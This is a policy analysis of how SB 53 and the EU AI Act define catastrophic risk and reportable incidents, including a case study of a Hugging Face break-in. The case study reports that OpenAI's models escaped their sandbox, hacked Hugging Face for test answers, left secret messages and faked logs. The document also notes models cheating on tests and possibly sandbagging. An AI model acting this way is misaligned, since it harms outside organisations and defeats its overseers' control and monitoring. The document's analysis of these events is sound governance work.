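SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of casualties and dollars, so a developer assessing that risk has to estimate harm that hasn't happened yet. This is harder than an aircraft operator's task of estimating the repair bill for a fence that is already damaged. The developer's main evidence comes from evaluations, which produce scores, such as six successes in ten attempts, rather than estimates of casualties or dollars.

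### From a score to an amount of harm

To convert a score into casualties or dollars, a developer also has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would do. The harm also depends on the developer's safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A capability test would not have revealed that gap because it was in the company's safeguards.

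Tests also stop being informative when models get too good at them. Failing a test is some evidence that a danger is absent, but passing shows only that the model is at least that capable. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

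### A worked conversion for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a way to convert test scores into expected harm. They want a minimum threshold that applies to every company and that outsiders can check. Their method multiplies the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm each successful attack causes. It can be applied, for example, to ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals take over a network and demand payment.

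1. **Scenarios.** The researchers divide cybercrime into ten types of attack, from simple phishing to sabotage of critical infrastructure. Ransomware against large companies is one of the ten.
2. **Baseline harm.** They assume that criminals would make 50,000 such attempts a year without AI, succeed half the time and do $4 million in damage with each success. The baseline is 50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $100 billion.
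3. **Indicator.** They choose a test to stand in for the chance of success. In this one, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, so they use 60 percent.
4. **Added harm from AI.** They assume that the model leads to 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.
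5. **Total expected harm.** Adding up all ten types gives $67.9 billion a year if the developer offers the model to the public online. The researchers then adjust this for other kinds of release. Their estimate is about $136 billion if anyone can download the model, and $320 million if the developer admits only vetted customers.

To bring the public figure below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of its level with an open service (1 ÷ 67.9).

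The researchers repeatedly point out that most of these inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. They chose the baseline figures to match an outside estimate of yearly cybercrime damage, which was $500 billion with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60 percent success rate is also uncertain. When they instead multiplied the chances of success at each stage of an attack, they got 8.4 percent, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The calculation might also underestimate the damage, because it counts only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 percent, they would cause another $20 billion in damage.

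The test score has little effect on the total, because most of the total comes from phishing and other simpler crimes that the test doesn't measure. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm.

The total is also a poor guide to whether SB 53 applies. The 5,000 extra attempts produce 3,000 successful attacks, each doing $4 million in damage, or 1/250 of the statute's $1 billion threshold. SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, so none of the 3,000 would qualify, even though together they cost $12 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the $1 billion figure only as a rough reference point. Yearly expected harm fits the EU's definition better, which has no single-incident rule.

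The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time, using no more than 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). No model had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it twice in ten attempts that April, and OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold for it to cross. A shared threshold would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

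To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, the researchers would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. However, the method they name (Clopper–Pearson) gives a lower end above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky attempt would be enough. The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. The researchers would fix the number in advance, but whoever chose it would in effect be deciding how strict the threshold was.

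### Biological weapons and automated research

The method doesn't yet produce a figure for biological weapons, although they are on SB 53's list of pathways. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that researchers have almost nothing to check an estimate against.

The available tests also concentrate on the early stages of an attack. Models already score close to the maximum on some tests of planning knowledge, but there are no agreed tests for the later practical stages. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so better planning alone has a limited effect. Suppose an amateur has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of then completing the practical work. Even a model that guaranteed a correct plan would only double the overall chance, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Anterola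 and colleagues warn that the practical stages may not remain such a barrier, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are making them easier.

Anthropic has run trials that come closer to measuring the whole process. By the trials' scoring, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do worse on it.

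Anterola and colleagues handle automated AI research differently because it has no precedent and leads to no particular kind of injury. It could make every other danger arrive sooner, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They therefore measure the speed of AI progress directly and propose a threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months.

On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's best model scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 for the company's earlier models. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

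Anthropic's own threshold is double the normal rate of progress. The researchers treat it as equivalent to the threshold of five times the normal rate, since a year at double speed and three months at five times the speed both produce one extra year of progress. But the two thresholds would trigger warnings at different times. Mythos Preview was already past double speed on this measure, though only over about four months and without proof that AI had caused the acceleration.

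Because this threshold involves no estimate of deaths or damage, it is easier to calculate but unconnected to SB 53. Automated AI research is not one of the law's pathways, regardless of its speed.

### What public benchmarks cover

Developers also report scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether six popular benchmarks covered the abilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice tells providers to consider. They checked an AI model's labels against those of human experts on 597 of the benchmark questions, then used the model to label all 194,955. They then grouped the labels under the Code's four mandatory risks. The table gives the total for each risk, with some questions counted more than once.

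| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions about the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

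The high percentage for manipulation overstates its coverage, as the last column shows. Nearly all of the questions in this category test whether a model gives false answers or shows social bias. Fewer than one in 250 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone.

Even the low figure for CBRN weapons is probably too high. The labelling model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully. That is implausible for a mostly academic exam, and these questions make up more than half of the CBRN total.

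The study by Prandi and colleagues shows that general benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests of dangerous abilities. It does not show that companies skip such tests, because it used six mostly general benchmarks and left out specialised ones such as SecureBio's, which the researchers found in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Companies also run private tests, such as Anthropic's biology trials.

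In the more recent *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) started from the four risks and looked for tests that fit them. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and ran them on 18 models. They reworded each item and also placed it in a simulated workplace, to see whether a model that behaved safely in one version would do so in the others.

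Coverage is still uneven. Of the 12,039 responses that both of the project's AI graders scored, 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control, although these counts exclude tests that didn't need a grader. The researchers say experts may reasonably disagree about which legal category each benchmark belongs under.

The definition of harm should also affect how evaluators combine results. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both averaged about 72 out of 100 for safety. Counting only each model's worst response to each item lowered the scores to 50 for Gemma and 36 for Llama. If a law is about a single catastrophe, the worst response matters more, because one bad response may be enough to cause it. For a widespread harm such as biased hiring, the average is a better guide to how many people a model would affect.

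### Whether narrow definitions narrow the testing

Companies so far test for more than the dangers on SB 53's closed list, although such a list should lead them to test for little else. The simulated corporate attack is relevant to criminals who use a model as a tool, whereas SB 53 covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Companies also track automated AI research, which the law doesn't mention. Their main categories predate SB 53 and come more from their own frameworks than from the law.

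Manipulation fits the prediction better, since SB 53 doesn't cover it and it seldom has a formal threshold. But SB 53 can't have caused this at OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its main framework before California enacted the law. The EU's list later seems to have changed what OpenAI wrote about manipulation, but there is less evidence that it changed what the company measured.

Manipulation is also hard to test well. Emmerson and colleagues asked a reviewer whether their altered items still tested the same harm. The reviewer said yes for 83 percent of the 96 pairs, but for only 8 of the 16 reworded manipulation items. A small change in wording can turn propaganda into ordinary political argument. Manipulation was the lowest-scoring risk for seven of the nine companies in the index, which could reflect weak safeguards or unreliable tests.

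Researchers also measure harms that aren't catastrophic, such as discrimination. BBQ, one of the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined, has 58,492 questions about social bias, and no catastrophic-risk law prompted researchers to build it. It has the same problem as the cyber test, because a bias score doesn't show how many applicants a recruitment service would unfairly reject. That number depends on who uses the model and whether anyone checks its decisions.

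Evaluators have so far done more testing on the parts of the EU's broad definition that come with a list of specific risks. Emmerson and colleagues built their index around the Code's four mandatory risks and included no separate category for fundamental rights. They are academics with a limited budget, so their choice is weak evidence of what companies do. But it is what we would expect if evaluators need a named risk before they can design a test.

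### An outside reading of Anthropic's risk report

Even with good tests, someone must judge whether the results justify a conclusion about catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this judgment for the company's own models. Its misalignment section relies on a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Test results can support individual claims, but no single score establishes the conclusion. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

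In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

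Capability is the part of a safety argument that changes fastest. If a model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to cause harm, every more capable model needs a new argument, whereas good alignment or close monitoring might also keep the next model safe.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it did neither. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a view that ordinary readers could not have reached.

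Under SB 53, it would be hard to bring a case over a conclusion like Anthropic's. The state would have to show that the conclusion was false or misleading, but a poorly supported conclusion can still be true, and an independent reviewer agreed with this one despite finding the evidence inadequate. The EU's Code also covers how signatories assess a risk, so the AI Office could object to the reasoning even if it accepted the conclusion. This difference comes from the duties, not from the breadth of the definitions.

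METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. By August, according to the blogger's summary, Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

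METR had much better access for that review but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

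In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence before anyone audits conclusions. For example, a company could report how many times its models tried to get around monitoring in 100,000 internal sessions, and how many of those attempts its staff initially missed. An evaluator with access to the logs could check both figures without agreeing with the company on the probability of a catastrophe.

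## Which incidents the reporting definitions catch

SB 53 requires developers to report only individual events that meet its definition of a "critical safety incident". It doesn't require them to count how often their models try to get around monitoring. New York and Illinois will use the same definition from January 2027, while the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident". Most of the categories in both definitions cover only harm that has already happened, so a regulator may not hear about a dangerous event that did little damage. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 became a prominent test of the American definition.

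### The categories in the enacted texts

The table gives the American categories from AGORA's copy of SB 53. The European ones appear in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

| Law | Reportable event | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights | Yes, death or bodily injury |
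| California, New York, Illinois | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Yes, presumably more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| California, New York, Illinois | Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| California, New York, Illinois | A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
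| EU | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Yes |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU | Breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | A breach must have happened, but not necessarily an injury |
| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |

The American thresholds are uneven. A developer must report losing control of a model if one person breaks a wrist as a result, but generally need not report a loss of control that causes $900 million in damage and no injuries. A theft of model weights becomes reportable only when it leads to a death or an injury, which may happen months after the theft.

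SB 53 shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the event must already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that thieves have stolen its model and plan to use it in an attack the next day, the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply, because the theft doesn't meet the definition when nobody has been injured yet.

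The European definition sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage, and it has no list of pathways to harm. One death is enough, even if the AI system led to it "indirectly". The definition would easily cover the 200 deaths from the hospital network's faulty dosing update, which SB 53 does not cover. It is much broader than SB 53's definition on severity, pathways and causal link. But it is slightly narrower on the stage at which an incident counts, because it has no category for a model that deceives its developer without doing any damage.

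Several published accounts get the American definition wrong. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes SB 53 as covering weight theft that causes property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, mentions only incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception applies to only one of the four categories and covers only tests designed to produce the behaviour in question. These mistakes suggest that the narrow definition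 isn't especially easy to understand, though summaries always lose some detail.

### Ten incidents and a wider set of criteria

Gomez and colleagues examined whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They developed eight criteria, drawing on AI laws as of April 2026 and on reporting rules in fields such as public health and finance. They applied these criteria to ten incidents, most of them well documented, and asked whether the criteria would have flagged each one, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

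An assessor applies the criteria in order, first asking whether AI was a cause. The assessor then immediately escalates any event involving help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of control, even if nobody has been harmed. For any other event, the assessor considers whether it shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether the harm crosses borders and whether the event was a near miss. Five of the ten incidents ended as "escalate", meaning that countries should coordinate a response, two as "alert" and three as "discard".

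These results don't show how SB 53 or the AI Act would classify the same incidents, and those classifications could be very different. One incident that met the criteria for immediate escalation was an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude. At a legislative hearing in August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's representative estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on 30 organisations. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because people directed the campaign and espionage rarely causes bodily injury.

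The study identified a class of events that a harm-based trigger is likely to miss. In these cases, the developer sees the dangerous event, such as its model helping somebody with a biological weapon, but any harm happens outside the developer's systems. Doctors or police may see the harm without knowing that a model contributed to it, so the developer may never learn of the harm that would trigger its duty to report.

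Gomez and colleagues argue that three conditions together justify a report before any harm:

1. There is little time to intervene.
2. Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
3. No single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

A theft of model weights usually meets the first and third conditions. The second is harder to judge, because a rival company that wanted to copy the model might never hurt anybody. To avoid arguing this point case by case, the researchers list events that always require escalation. The World Health Organization does the same with smallpox, which countries must report no matter how few people are ill.

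The researchers also criticise both laws for assessing incidents one at a time. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image would come near SB 53's thresholds, and the law has no provision for counting the images together. By contrast, EU rules require financial companies to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

The EU's fundamental rights category covers a great deal on paper, but a developer can't easily turn it into a test that its staff could apply to an incident. The developer would have to identify every relevant legal obligation, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its own data.

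Ten incidents are too few to show how often the laws miss something important, and some of the classifications depended on judgment. The image case was classified as an escalation even though it did not reach the "severe" level in any category of harm on the study's numerical scale. The criteria also excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. So even without the harm requirement, a developer or regulator would still have to prove that a model played a part.

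Sidhu and colleagues, in their July 2026 review of research on AI incidents, found the same division over harm. Most official definitions require it, while some public databases also count near misses. The review lists several unsettled questions, including whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, which SB 53's "single incident" wording also leaves unclear. It also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Developers that relied on automated monitoring alone could therefore fail to discover, and so to report, many incidents.

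### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July.

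The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the committee's background paper. OpenAI's representative told the August hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data. The break-in was alarming as a sign of what the models could do, but the known harm was far below SB 53's thresholds.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked at the hearing whether the state had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had earlier described disclosure of such incidents as voluntary. Cal OES later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Mission Local also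 reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the break-in.

Cal OES did not say in either of its statements which part of the definition the event had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan had described the threshold as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and Snow referred back to her description. The lack of injuries and the limited damage are good reasons to rule out the three categories that require harm, but neither Bauer-Kahan nor Snow discussed the deception category, which does not require harm. OpenAI's representative declined to classify the event legally until the company had finished its investigation.

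### Applying the deception category

Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the break-in may meet one or more of this category's three elements, but that it is much less clear whether it meets all three.

The first element is that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. An escape is not deceptive in itself. OpenAI's models bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the company's test with stolen answers, which looks a lot like cheating, but they may have just used every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports didn't show whether the models had hidden their actions.

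The evidence of deception became stronger in August. According to Mission Local, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports that records of the models' reasoning suggest some recognised they were exceeding the test's intended scope but continued. Faking a log is much closer to deception than escaping is, but the state would still have to show that the models faked the logs to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Cal OES had announced its reading of the law before the investigators published their report.

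The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The break-in happened during an evaluation, so whether this exception applies depends on what "this behavior" means. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably means the specific deception. As far as they knew, OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, not to see whether the models would attack a real company. On that reading, the exception doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that it was testing whether models could get past computer defences, and that getting past OpenAI's own defences was much the same behaviour. That argument is weaker, because a test of whether models can get past defences on a set task isn't designed to make them break into systems outside it.

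Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to satisfy is the last, which requires the incident to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that can hack without human direction is more dangerous, but so are most models that are more capable than their predecessors. The break-in caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, so its connection to a future catastrophe is fairly remote. But the models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three pathways in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

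SB 53 also doesn't specify how to measure the increase in risk. Suppose OpenAI had estimated the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack by its models at 1 in 10,000 before the break-in and 1 in 1,000 afterwards. The risk would be ten times as high but still small, and a court could emphasise either fact. OpenAI could also argue that the models had been equally dangerous all along, so the incident had revealed the risk without increasing it. The requirement that an incident increase the risk was a late addition to the bill.

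The state would have to establish all three elements. If a lawyer gave it a 70 percent chance of proving deception, 80 percent on the evaluation exception and 30 percent on increased risk, its overall chance would be about 17 percent, assuming the three were independent.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer may need a full investigation to answer these questions, although a report is meant to give the government information it doesn't yet have. The METR and Redwood findings appeared about six weeks after the break-in. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, but doesn't specify whether that period starts when the developer discovers the event or the facts that bring it within the definition.

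The European definition doesn't clearly cover the break-in either. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, so the break-in would have to count as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, such as the right to protection of personal data. The Commission may read the definition more broadly, since it considered that the May incident involving RubyGems had to be reported. It can also question OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in under the much broader duty to assess systemic risk.

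Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill's reporting duty didn't depend on deception. But it did require that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53's final element.

### What the state can learn without a report

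The state learned about the break-in without a mandatory report. OpenAI published a summary, discussed the case at a security conference and gave outside investigators access to its records. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that this voluntary information was probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53. She may well be right, because a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use.

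The case is weaker evidence that companies will disclose incidents nobody else has noticed. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole event secret. OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. Mission Local reports that the METR and Redwood investigators covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to another incident from May, in which its models hijacked a German website.

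OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents. A partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models used that connection, rather than breaking out, to enter the systems of three real organisations. Meta later found that its models had done something similar. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

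A broader definition alone would not have made Anthropic report the three incidents earlier, because SB 53's deadline starts at discovery and Anthropic discovered them only when it searched its old logs. The law requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, but it doesn't specify how often the company must look or what it must examine.

SB 53 also requires large developers to report some information even when no incident has occurred. They must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The summaries could be valuable because a company may not have released its most capable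 models. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

A developer only has to summarise its assessments, so it could report that the overall risk was low without mentioning a particular escape. The law doesn't define "internal use", so a company might argue that testing a model doesn't count as using it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty applies only when a company assesses a risk, the company has a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. But the developers largely decide how demanding that process is.

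SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public records law, so the public won't see them. It expressly allows the state to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

### Too many reports or too few

A broader reporting definition might produce more reports than the state could use. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every critical safety incident report from a developer. Sidhu and colleagues note that broader reporting could increase the burden on authorities, particularly if staff have to read the reports themselves.

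The size of that burden would depend on the wording. Arnold and Llerena point out that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If the law covered every attempt to cheat, and six companies each recorded ten a day, Cal OES would receive about 21,900 reports a year. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would produce far fewer, judging by the incidents companies have disclosed so far. OpenAI doesn't seem worried about the number of reports, since it asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

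The reporting definitions may already catch too few incidents. When Bauer-Kahan asked about reports received, Snow gave no number, and Cal OES's first annual summary isn't due until 2027. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law requiring reports only after mass casualties or enormous damage will give the government little new information.

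The Hugging Face case shows that a break-in serious enough to prompt demands from Congress for answers can fall outside California's reporting duty, at least as the state interprets it. It also shows that lawyers can disagree about a definition that contains exact figures. It doesn't show how often developers leave similar incidents undisclosed, because the known cases are the ones that somebody disclosed. Nor is it good evidence of evasion, since OpenAI disclosed an event that the state didn't think the company had to report.

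Cal OES must combine and anonymise the information in its annual summaries. Because there are only a handful of large developers, it may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying them. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether no incidents qualified or a developer wrongly decided that none did.

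## Lawsuits under general laws and challenges for vagueness

California officials considered the Hugging Face break-in too small to trigger SB 53's reporting duty, but the state had other laws to use. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Both laws are far older than generative AI, and neither requires a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. This made it much easier for the state to bring a case. It also makes the result hard to predict, because a court may have to decide what counts as an unfair way to test an AI model.

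### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight.

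The case covers more than one break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one incident, experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state still has to prove its allegations, and "lost control" could mean anything from a serious intrusion to an agent briefly opening a blocked website.

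The state did not bring a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption lists only the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, and the opening allegations don't mention SB 53. Yet some of those allegations, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards, are close to what SB 53 prohibits. To win on these points under SB 53, the state would have to show that the policies belonged to OpenAI's legally required framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk, neither of which the UCL requires.

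### What the state has to prove

The UCL prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state needs to prove only one of the three.

A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks almost any other law, so the state could still base part of its claim on a breach of SB 53. That would raise all the same disputes about SB 53's definitions. The state could also cite California's computer crime law, but that law mostly covers people who knowingly enter a system without permission. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, so the state would struggle to show that the company knew at the time.

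The fraud claim looks more promising. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to prove that anybody relied on them or lost money. It is also fairly easy to compare a promise of constant oversight with what happened. OpenAI's best reply may be that it had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state uses those warnings as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but OpenAI can use them as evidence that the public knew of it too.

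"Unfair" is the least certain of the three. California courts have used several tests for it. In one, they weigh the harm from a practice against its benefits, and in another, they decide whether the practice violates a policy found in a specific law. Under the first test, OpenAI could argue that companies must test hacking skills to make models safe, and the state could answer that a better-isolated test would have had the same benefit. Under the second, the two sides would have to argue about which law contains the policy.

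The nuisance claim requires that a considerable number of people suffer a substantial and unreasonable interference with their health, comfort or use of property. Blocked roads and polluted rivers are traditional examples. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

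The known damage at Hugging Face was limited, so the state has to rely on the danger to everyone else who uses a connected computer. Courts can treat a serious threat as a nuisance before anyone is hurt, as they have with badly stored explosives. But the main remedy for a nuisance is an order to end it, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. A judge who believed this might conclude that little of the nuisance remained.

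Courts have reached different results in earlier nuisance cases. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, despite knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a product. OpenAI's models caused damage during testing, before any sale. That is arguably closer than either case to a traditional nuisance, in which a factory's operations harm its neighbours.

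### Penalties without a threshold

California is seeking an injunction, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to Boone.

A penalty of $2,500 per violation is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the two OpenAI entities that the state has named would together owe $400,000. If the court instead counts each customer who saw a misleading statement, and there were 100,000 of them, one defendant alone would owe $250 million. An earlier UCL case, over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, has already led to a penalty of that size. A California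 trial judge counted about 275,000 violations, set the penalty at $1,250 each and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $302 million.

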